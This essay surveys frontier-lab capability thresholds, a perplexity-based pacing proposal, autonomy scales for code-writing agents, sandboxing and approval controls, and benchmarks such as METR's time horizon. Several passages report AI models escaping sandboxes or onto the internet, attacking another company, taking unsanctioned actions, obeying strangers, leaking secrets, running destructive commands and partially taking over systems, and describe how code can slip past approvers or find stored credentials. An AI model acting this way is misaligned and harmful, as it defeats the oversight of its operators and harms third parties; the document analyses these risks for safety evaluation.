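### Which thresholds models have reached

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the "AI R&D-4" threshold, which at the time meant being able to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. As an extra precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

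Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research, only the higher one for replacing the entire research staff or doubling the rate of progress. It looks a little as if Anthropic relaxed its standard just as the models came close to meeting it. But the main worry at the lower level was sabotage from within, which the threshold for misaligned systems now covers. Anthropic also concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

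Models have improved considerably since Opus 4.6, and the evidence has become harder for outsiders to see. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic publishes some of its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including an estimate of how much of its AI research is led by AI.

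OpenAI's most serious published finding concerns cybersecurity, where it rated GPT-5.6 as High. In July 2026, some experts argued that its models had already passed that level. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that a model had exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's code, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. He thought that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article also raises the possibility that the threshold requires a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

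OpenAI later announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a newer model, citing test results and expert assessments. Although this falls short of finding that the model has those capabilities, it is the right way to use a threshold, because waiting for proof would mean waiting until the model had done damage.

There is less outside evidence on self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line* notes that outside organisations helped evaluate GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks and for deliberately hiding its abilities, but no outside evaluator assessed self-improvement. It calls for independent bodies to decide when a model has crossed a threshold, because the company has a large commercial interest in the answer. That concern applies to all three frameworks, though METR's experience suggests that access alone won't be enough if the company can redact the most useful evidence.

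### One approval short of the threshold

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's objection to these frameworks still applies. An agent can fail a test of whether it can work alone because it needs one trivial approval, as the money-earning agent in their example would.

How much this objection matters depends on why the agent needs the person. If its developers added the approval step, testers can remove it and see what the agent does, and a capability threshold works as intended. The objection is much stronger when the agent can't do one small part of the task, such as passing an identity check. The test then records a failure, even though any user could do that part in seconds.

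One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks is to find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. This criterion is open to the objection that it excludes a model that needs only a little human help, which an attacker would willingly provide.

The same problem could arise in AI research. A laboratory's models might do everything except choose between two finished experiments, which takes a researcher ten minutes a day. These models can't "fully substitute" for the staff, so they fail Anthropic's automation test. They might still pass the acceleration test, which measures how fast AI improves regardless of who approves the work, and this is a good reason to have both tests. The weakness of the acceleration test is that a company may not notice faster progress until it is well under way, although Anthropic also counts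 acceleration that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

But if those ten minutes determine what the laboratory works on for the next month, the researcher still has a lot of control, and a test that ignored this would overstate the agent's autonomy. The test should measure how much the agent's success depends on the person's judgment. A pass or fail can't show that, and neither can a time horizon (the length of task that an agent can complete) if the agent attempts every task alone. A test would have to vary how much help the agent gets and record how the results change.

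### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

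Under the two principles described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

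Their suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ" and which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and testers record the probability *p* it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8 and a loss of about 2.08. If that probability rises to 1/4, perplexity falls to 4 and the loss to about 1.39. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that companies agree not to go below.

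A company can calculate perplexity from the loss it measures during training, which makes it easier to establish than whether a model could replace the company's research staff. However, perplexity does not directly measure autonomy. It describes the model before anyone has given it tools, a harness or a task, and it does not measure what people still control. The proposal addresses control only through the conditions for passing each limit.

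Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The most important problem with a limit on loss is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for results such as working code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

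Companies could also game the measure. Kaplan argues that they could change their training, with almost no drawback, so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same criticism in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They point out that an extremely capable model could do without the letter Z, which would presumably make it bad at predicting ordinary text. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than none and could form part of a stronger set of rules.

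Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also includes the reply's point that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

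Pachocki had anticipated part of this. According to Larsen and colleagues, the original proposal already listed advances outside pretraining as a challenge, along with the difficulty of comparing companies' figures, the weak connection between perplexity and tests that people can act on, and uncertainty about perplexity's lowest possible value. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much to rely on a single number.

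Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the companies' existing thresholds than perplexity is, and a model's ability to evade monitoring gives some indication of whether people could keep control. The speedup of AI research will be difficult to use as a limit. Anthropic has revised its definition of that speedup twice since February, and wrote in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

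## Whether writing and running code amounts to full control

Hugging Face's scale grades agents by how much of the program the model controls. It classes any agent that writes and runs new code as fully autonomous, the highest level, and its table lists only the system as being in control. An ordinary coding agent therefore reaches the top of this scale, though it is far below the AI companies' highest thresholds. Mitchell and colleagues justify this classification by arguing that "complete freedom for code creation and execution enables the potential to override human control". Hugging Face had put it more bluntly in an earlier blog post, saying that agents whose code goes beyond the developer's options would have "the ability to override all human control".

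Many agents in everyday use write and run code. If that amounts to full control, people have given up far more control than most realise.

### From code to control

Neither text sets out the argument step by step, but it seems to go like this:

1. Code can express any computation.
2. An agent that writes and runs code is therefore not confined to the functions its developers listed.
3. So the agent can override human control.

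A general-purpose programming language can express any computation, given enough time and memory, which is a standard result in computer science. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* says that people designed programming languages specifically to express what computers do. An agent that requests tools by name usually gets one result at a time. A program can pass the result of one tool straight to another, repeat an action for every item on a list, or act only if a condition is met.

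An agent that can write and run code isn't confined to the functions its developers listed, but the functions it writes give it no new powers if its code can only combine tools the developers chose.

An agent that can create new functions cannot necessarily override human control. A computation by itself changes nothing outside the computer's memory. To open a file, start another program or send a message, a program has to make a request to the operating system, which can refuse it. The system receiving a message can also refuse what it requests. An agent could write a working program to transfer a company's savings, but the bank would reject the transfer unless the program supplied a valid key. A random 128-bit key would be impractical to guess because it has 2¹²⁸ possible values (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), and a program that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try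 them all.

The conclusion therefore depends on at least three more premises:

- The code can reach the systems through which people exercise control, such as the live product, the monitoring software or the machine that runs the agent.
- Those systems accept its commands, because the agent holds the right credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of authority) or can get them.
- Nobody can veto the code before it takes effect, or stop it in time.

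The model must also be able to write the program in question, but that is becoming the easiest condition to meet.

Perhaps "complete freedom" is meant to include having no limits on what the agent's code can reach and nobody able to refuse it anything. Such an agent clearly could override human control, but because it has no limits rather than because it can write and run code. The table's definition requires only that the model create and run new code, so it covers far more agents than this argument applies to.

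The three premises can also be true of an agent that never writes a program. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that an agent connected to a bank account to buy things could drain the account. It would need only a payment tool, the credentials and nobody checking. Clicking and typing are functions that any developer could list in advance, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent that uses them to operate a computer through the screen could delete files, impersonate its user on social media or spend money with a saved credit card, all without setting off a warning.

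### The parts of control

"Control" covers several decisions and powers, and developers can hand over some of them while keeping the rest.

| Part of control | Does running self-written code transfer it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | No | Who or what sends the request |
| Choosing the steps | Partly. A multi-step agent already chooses its steps, but one program can contain many that nobody sees separately | How much the harness lets a single program do |
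| Deciding when to continue | Partly. The model controls the loops inside its program | The harness's limits on steps and time |
| Creating new functions | Yes | The language and libraries available |
| Approving consequential actions | No, but approval becomes harder | The rules in the harness and the people who apply them |
| Holding credentials | No, unless the code can find them | Where people store passwords and keys |
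| Stopping the run | No, but stopping may take longer | Off-switches and time limits that the code can't change |

The agent fully takes over only one part of control, the creation of new functions. People keep several other parts but may find them harder to exercise.

An approver can easily judge a tool request such as "send this message to this customer", but to approve a program they have to work out what it will do, which can be difficult even for an expert. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can predict the behaviour of every program. If a two-line program downloads a file and runs it, the approver can't tell from the program what the file contains, and the file's owner could change it after the approval.

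Running code doesn't give an agent any passwords, but it makes carelessly stored ones much easier to find, since a short program can search every file on a computer. Some agents don't need to search because they already have access to the credentials. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging services. When installed on a personal computer, it can by default use all the files, credentials and services there, according to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026).

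Stopping a run can also take longer. Hugging Face lets users interrupt a smolagents agent, but the agent stops only at the end of its current step. This matters little for a quick search, but if the step is a program, the user has to wait for it to finish or reach its time limit. A program that can start other programs could also leave one running after the agent has stopped, and someone would then have to find and stop it or shut down the machine.

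### Limits on what the code can do

Developers can limit an agent's code in several ways, which affect different premises of the argument.

A list of permitted imports restricts which libraries the agent's code can load. This is useful because much of a Python program's ability to affect things outside itself comes from libraries, but permitting one more library can undo a lot of the restriction. For example, Hugging Face shows developers how to let an agent read a web page by permitting two libraries, one that fetches pages and one that extracts information from them. The library that fetches pages can also send data to websites, so a developer who wanted the agent to read one page has also let the agent's code send out whatever it can read.

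In smolagents, parts of a permitted library may need separate permission. For example, permitting the mathematics library `numpy` doesn't automatically permit its random-number component, `numpy.random`. This is strict but sensible, because a library that seems harmless can give access to a dangerous one.

A restricted interpreter, which is software that runs code but refuses certain operations, enforces rules of this kind. In smolagents, execution stops when the code attempts a forbidden operation. But the interpreter normally runs on the developer's own computer, so a flaw in it could expose everything else there.

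Hugging Face's advice on running model-written code is not entirely consistent. Its guided tour says that running the code locally "should be safe" because of the restrictions, while its *smolagents documentation* describes isolation from the local environment as the only secure way. The stricter advice seems better, at least for an agent that reads web pages or emails from strangers, since these could contain instructions meant to mislead it.

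A sandbox isolates the agent's code. Hugging Face's *smolagents* supports four options: Docker, which can run the code in a sealed-off part of the developer's own machine, and the services Modal, Blaxel and E2B. If the code deletes every file in the sandbox, the developer can throw the sandbox away and start another.

A sandbox can have an internet connection, so blocking network access is a separate measure. Without that block, the sandbox protects the developer's computer but not anyone else's. If a developer puts the key to a customer database in the sandbox and leaves the network on, the agent's code can delete the customers' records without escaping the sandbox.

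Import limits, restricted interpreters, sandboxes and network blocks mostly restrict what an agent can access. They don't determine whether a person must approve an action, and Hugging Face's table doesn't include them. The table could therefore give the same example code, `create_code(user_request); execute()`, for an agent that can only do arithmetic and one that can shut down a company's website.

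### Built-in security at the first four levels

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that the boundary at code-writing matters for security. At the first four levels, they say, developers control the code that an agent can access, which gives them a built-in way to contain a security problem, such as blocking communication with third parties. But a fully autonomous agent can create breaches that its developers didn't foresee.

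The claim is reasonable for an agent with only narrow tools. If the surfing company's agent can only look up the weather, travel distances, staff availability and company documents, it has no obvious way to send a customer's details to a stranger.

The levels blur when one of the tools is a command line, as they do with the Python interpreter in smolagents' default toolbox. The model can write a program and pass it as the tool's argument, so even a system that makes a single tool call can meet the table's definition of full autonomy. Many coding agents have a command line.

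Hugging Face could respond by counting any agent with a command line as fully autonomous. That would be consistent, but the grade would depend on what the tools can do rather than on the form of the program. A reviewer would also have to decide how general a tool must be before it counts. For example, a database query is also a small program, and some database systems accept queries that change or delete records.

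Narrow tools can also cause unforeseen breaches. An agent with one tool for reading company files and another for sending email could send the payroll to a stranger without writing any code. Mitchell and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that operations that seem safe individually could combine in harmful ways.

Developers keep some built-in control even at the top level. The paper's example of a precaution, blocking communication with third parties, works for an agent that writes its own code if the block is in the sandbox's network settings.

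If an agent can run new code, through a command line or otherwise, checking each tool is not enough, and developers also have to secure the environment in which the code runs. This is usually harder, because they have to anticipate everything the code could reach. Mitchell and colleagues are right that code-writing agents need more care, but a developer who assumed the first four levels were secure could leave a command line unprotected.

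### One coding agent in three set-ups

The coding agent that repairs a login fault shows how much depends on the set-up, even with the same model, loop and command line. The agent can plan and complete the whole repair from a stated goal, but it can't reliably tell when a problem is beyond its abilities.

In the first set-up, the agent works in a sealed sandbox on a copy of the program, with no network connection or credentials. The user can read its log and switch it off but can't otherwise intervene. When the agent finishes, a colleague reviews the repair before anyone uses it.

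In the second, the agent works on the company's network. It reads files and runs tests freely, but a developer must approve any command that changes a shared system, and the developer enters any required password.

In the third case, the agent has live credentials for the product and the customer database, needs no approval, and releases its own repairs. The team can read the log and switch the agent off.

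The table gives the most plausible grade for each set-up. Hugging Face has two rows because the definition in the paper's text ("beyond predefined constraints") is stricter than the one in the paper's own table.

| Scale | Sealed sandbox | Human approval | Live credentials, no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, table | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Hugging Face, text | Not fully autonomous | Probably not | Probably fully autonomous |
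| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | L5 (observer) | L4 (approver) | L5 (observer) |
| Mirsky | L2 | L2 | L2 |
| ExxonMobil, capability | C4 | C4 | C4 |
| ExxonMobil, permission | A3 | A3 | A4 |

Hugging Face's table assigns an agent the same level whether it can damage only a disposable copy of the data or every customer's records. The definition in the paper's text would distinguish these cases, but only if "constraints" includes sandboxes and approval steps, which the paper doesn't make clear.

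Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale puts the sandboxed agent and the one with live credentials at the top, and the one that needs approval below them. This is correct by their definition, since the user has no more say over the sandboxed agent than over the one with live credentials, but it would be misleading as a ranking of danger. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows for this difference in danger, suggesting that L5 agents may be justified in a closed environment where their actions can't affect the outside world. The agent that needs approval would drop to L1 if the developer had to approve every action instead of only the consequential ones.

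The L2 grades reflect the assumption that the agent can't judge its own limits. Mirsky requires the ability to do so from L3 upwards. An agent with that ability might reach L4 in the sandbox, which resembles the fenced warehouse in Mirsky's example of that level, even though its power to run code would be the same.

In ExxonMobil's framework, writing code is fairly ordinary. A C3 agent, which Zheng and colleagues compare to a junior operator, may write and run code to analyse a dataset, but its permission can go no higher than A3. The login agent is C4 because it plans open-ended work from a goal. Its permission stays at A3 when it works in the sandbox, where people can discard its changes, or when people approve its consequential steps. It rises to A4 when nobody approves those steps. It doesn't reach A5, because the company has delegated repairs and releases, not the running of an operation.

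ExxonMobil's permission level is therefore the clearest guide to the danger in this example, although it doesn't distinguish between the two safer set-ups. Assigning it takes more work than reading a line of code, because reviewers have to consider the agent's whole operating environment, including the harness and the organisation around it.

The sealed sandbox limits what the agent can do during the run, but the agent's repair eventually goes into the live product. If the reviewing colleague misses a flaw, the flawed code will run there with the product's own credentials. The company's control over the result therefore depends on the review.

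### Shell access at Mirsky's L2

*Agents of Chaos* gives agents with very broad powers the same L2 grade as the agent with access to a customer database. Shapira and colleagues set up agents with OpenClaw, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a larger one), with a chat service and an email account. The agents had unrestricted command-line (shell) access and could edit their own operating instructions. Some also had administrator rights.

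These agents are fully autonomous according to Hugging Face's table. They would probably be at the top of LangChain's scale too, since they can change their own instructions and code. Yet Shapira and colleagues place them at Mirsky's L2. The agents sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. Mirsky is one of the paper's authors, so the L2 rating is unlikely to be a misreading of the scale.

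The agents also did surprisingly little on their own initiative. OpenClaw can prompt an agent every 30 minutes to check for work, and an agent can schedule its own tasks, so in principle it could keep working towards a goal for days. The agents rarely did this, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. This was partly because software faults often stopped scheduled tasks from running, but even after fixing the set-up, the researchers didn't see the agents use these features without explicit instructions.

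The agents' skill was uneven. People often had to install software for them, but one agent set up an email service over several hours by comparing providers, finding suitable tools and correcting its mistakes. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, models from early 2026, and newer models would probably need less help.

The agents acted unsafely despite their low grade for autonomy. They obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. One agent, which was supposed to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. It could run almost any command but chose badly, and a grade based on code execution measures only what an agent is able to run.

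In some of the failures, the agent obeyed a stranger, so its owner lost control but the agent didn't really gain it. Shapira and colleagues also report partial system takeover. Shell access made such failures more serious because anyone who could influence the agent could use it to run commands on its machine.

The researchers limited the damage by keeping the agents off personal computers. Owners could then choose which services to share and how much access to give, such as letting an agent read a calendar but not change it. The agents' use of the shell was unrestricted, but what they could do with it depended on what the owner had connected.

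The scales can rate the same agent very differently. Zheng and colleagues note that some people may consider OpenClaw close to C5, the highest capability level, which requires an agent to run an entire operation independently for long periods. They call this debatable, and agents that get stuck installing their own software don't seem close to C5. An OpenClaw agent can be at the top of Hugging Face's scale, near the top of ExxonMobil's capability scale in some people's view, and two steps from the bottom of Mirsky's.

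### When the limits fail

A defender of Hugging Face's scale could reply that sandboxes and approval rules depend on the skill of the people who build them. An agent that can run code can also test its sandbox for weaknesses, perhaps trying thousands of variations in a few minutes. An agent with four narrow tools has far fewer things to try. Mitchell and colleagues similarly say it can be unclear whether an agent might design a process that overrides one of its safeguards.

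This is a good reply, because limits do fail. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. That is an improvement, but it doesn't mean the model never escapes. Hugging Face's scale doesn't reflect such improvements, because an agent that writes and runs code gets the same grade however rarely it escapes.

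People may also give an agent the access themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK government test in which the testers deliberately enabled internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the earlier model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

Developers can reduce the danger by combining different kinds of limits. If a sandbox and an approval step each failed once in twenty attempts, and the failures were independent, both would fail only once in four hundred. Real failures are probably not independent, because a model that is good at finding flaws in a sandbox may also be good at writing a program that looks harmless to an approver. Keeping all credentials away from the agent adds protection, because an agent that escapes the sandbox still has to get other systems to accept its commands.

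The reply therefore gives developers a strong reason to take more precautions with agents that run code, but it doesn't show that these agents already have full control. An agent that could get around its restrictions is still bound by them until it does. How much developers should worry depends on how likely the agent is to try, how well the restrictions would hold, and what the agent could access if they failed.

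### What code execution is evidence of

An agent's ability to run code is good evidence that its developers can't list everything it might do, and that they need to decide where the code runs and what the code can access. Whether an agent can run code is therefore a useful first question in a security review.

The ability to write and run code is much weaker evidence about people's role in the agent's work. It doesn't establish who chose the goal, whether anyone can refuse an action, whose credentials the agent holds or how quickly someone can stop it. An agent with this ability may still be incompetent, as the case of the disabled email client shows.

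Code-writing will also become less useful as a marker of the highest level as more agents do it. Zheng and colleagues argue that autonomy levels tied to technical details risk becoming obsolete, and that definitions should depend on observable behaviour and decision-making authority instead. Code-writing seems to be one such detail. When few agents ran their own code, the label "fully autonomous" applied to an unusual group, but it now covers both a homework helper that runs code to add up numbers and an agent that can delete a company's database. A list of the login agent's credentials would be more useful than this label to anyone deciding whether to leave the agent unattended.

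## How benchmarks and other tests measure the transfer of control

An agent's owners can judge from a list of its credentials how much damage it could do, but not how much of the work they have handed over to it. Researchers try to measure how much has been handed over before an agent goes into use by giving it tasks to do alone, reading its code, or letting it ask for help and recording how much it needs. Tests of agents working alone are the most developed of these methods, but they provide the least information about control.

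### What a success rate leaves out

The benchmark OSWorld has 369 tasks that involve popular web and desktop applications. TheAgentCompany has 175 tasks that an employee at a software company might do. The usual score on both is the share of tasks that an agent completes without its user's help.

This result measures capability, because the testers allow no user involvement for any agent. If one agent completes 60% of the tasks and another 40%, differences in supervision can't explain the gap. The coding agent that repairs login faults would get the same score whether its owners planned to run it in a sealed sandbox, with an approval step or with live credentials, although these set-ups leave people with very different amounts of control.

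A benchmark can penalise an agent for handing control back if nobody is there to respond. Suppose two agents are equally good at office work, but one is built to ask before it deletes anything. That agent waits for an answer, and the benchmark records a failure. A company might well prefer the one that asks, yet that agent's developers could raise its score by removing the request for confirmation.

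*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also rejects capability scores as a measure of autonomy. Lassiter and Bent agree in their September 2026 survey of agent tests, and add that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Their claim about most evaluations is probably right, but it is an informed impression. They don't give a count, and their one example is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which is a set of definitions with no tasks attached.

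### METR's time horizon

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 90% on easy tasks may be less impressive than 30% on hard ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), written for the evaluator METR, proposed using the time a skilled person needs to do a task as a common unit.

The researchers used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person three seconds. Another, making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster, takes eight hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each agent then attempted each task alone about eight times.

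Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to this decline:

*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the human time for the task. The researchers estimate *h* and *β* from the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the agent's "50% time horizon". A larger *β* means *p* falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

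Suppose a hypothetical agent has *h* = 120 minutes and *β* = 0.6. With logarithms to base 2, each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the expression inside σ. A 30-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is σ(1.2), or 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, which gives 23%. For an 80% chance, the expression has to reach about 1.39, which takes 2.3 halvings, so the agent's 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

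The same agent can therefore have a horizon of two hours or of 24 minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be. The gap was similar for real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of the leading models rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

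By 2026 the tasks were almost too short to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks and that the human times for these are more often guesses. In May, METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it then had. Companies have since released stronger models, so 12 hours is no longer a good estimate of what the best agents can do.

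METR updated the test in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of METR's own account that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

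Several re-analyses suggest that the growth rate is more dependable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

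The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that most reasonable alternatives lower the recent 50% horizons and often raise the 80% ones. Changing the tasks had less effect. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task set in January, the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty for AI. They re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also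 note that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

The horizon's growth rate is more certain than the horizon itself. Forecasters of AI progress can rely mainly on the growth rate, but a manager deciding which jobs to hand over to an agent needs the horizon.

### What a long horizon implies about delegation

METR notes that the hours in a time horizon describe how long a task takes a person, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed. Conversely, an agent can work unattended and still have a short horizon, which might be only minutes for the calculator agent.

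An agent also fails half the time at its 50% horizon, which is far too often for most work that nobody checks. On the invented agent's curve, the horizon for 99% reliability would be about 36 seconds, but that figure is rough because it comes from the far end of a fitted curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would heavily affect the results.

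The failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could safely hand over the tasks that the agent always completes if it could identify them in advance, but the horizon doesn't help it do so.

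The human times come from people who were new to the work. On a small set of real changes to METR's software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors new to the work took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own programmers, and that the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. A task rated at two hours might therefore take a company's own programmer between 7 and 24 minutes, so handing it over would save less time than the rating suggests.

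Most jobs are also messier than the test. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. The November update included some work that needs more judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and that the METR researchers who scored them found none of them useful.

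Similarly, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

The horizon is still useful for decisions about control. An agent with a ten-minute horizon needs someone to break a day's work into small pieces and check each one, whereas an agent with a ten-hour horizon might need someone only to set the goal and inspect the result. A longer horizon therefore makes it practical for people to withdraw, much as Morris and colleagues say that capability "unlocks" autonomy. But the test doesn't record the decisions that determine whether people have withdrawn.

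The test also can't distinguish an agent that gives up from one that would have asked for help. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed attempts by OpenAI's o1 and found that the model had abandoned the task too early in 16 of them. In an office, it might have asked a colleague for help in some of those cases and finished the job.

### Reading the code instead of running the agent

An agent's code contains some of the decisions that a benchmark leaves out, such as whether the program pauses for a person. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried grading agents by reading this code without running it. They studied AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and ten applications that use it.

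"Measuring AI Agent Autonomy: Towards a Scalable Approach with Code Inspection" scores agents on impact and oversight. Impact is what the agent can affect, which depends on its possible actions and its environment. Oversight is how far people can direct and monitor the agent, which depends on three other attributes. Reviewers grade each attribute on a three-level scale by looking for particular settings in the code, such as AutoGen's `human_input_mode`, which can be `ALWAYS`, `TERMINATE` or `NEVER`.

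| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications at each grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Preset tools | Runs any code | 0, 2, 8 |
| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Docker container | Internet and the local machine | 1, 2, 7 |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed order of steps | Flexible, but with a limit | No set end | 2, 5, 3 |
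| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 |
| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 |

This is closer to a measure of control than a success rate is. It also separates features that Hugging Face's scale combines, so an application that runs any code can still get a low score for its environment or for consulting its user. It avoids the expense and risk of running the agent, and a developer can use it before the agent is finished.

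Three researchers scored each application. Their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was highest for orchestration (0.67) and lowest for actions (0.30). The low figure for actions is a little surprising, because whether an agent can run arbitrary code sounds like the easiest of the five questions. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or other frameworks, which complicates the review. A Python interpreter hidden in a toolbox, as in smolagents, would cause the same difficulty.

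Part of the gap probably arises because kappa is corrected for chance agreement. Eight of the ten applications ended up with the same grade for actions, so the reviewers would often have agreed by chance. If their individual scores were distributed like the final ones, they would have agreed almost as often on actions (about 78% of the time) as on orchestration (about 80%).

The human-in-the-loop scores are harder to defend. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama, each have one component that consults a person and others that run without one. The published criteria put this mixture in the middle grade, yet the reviewers gave Dream Team the highest grade for autonomy and GraphRag_Ollama the lowest. The difference may be justified if the person provides the main input in one application and only a fallback in the other, but then the reviewers were judging the person's importance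 and not just checking a setting.

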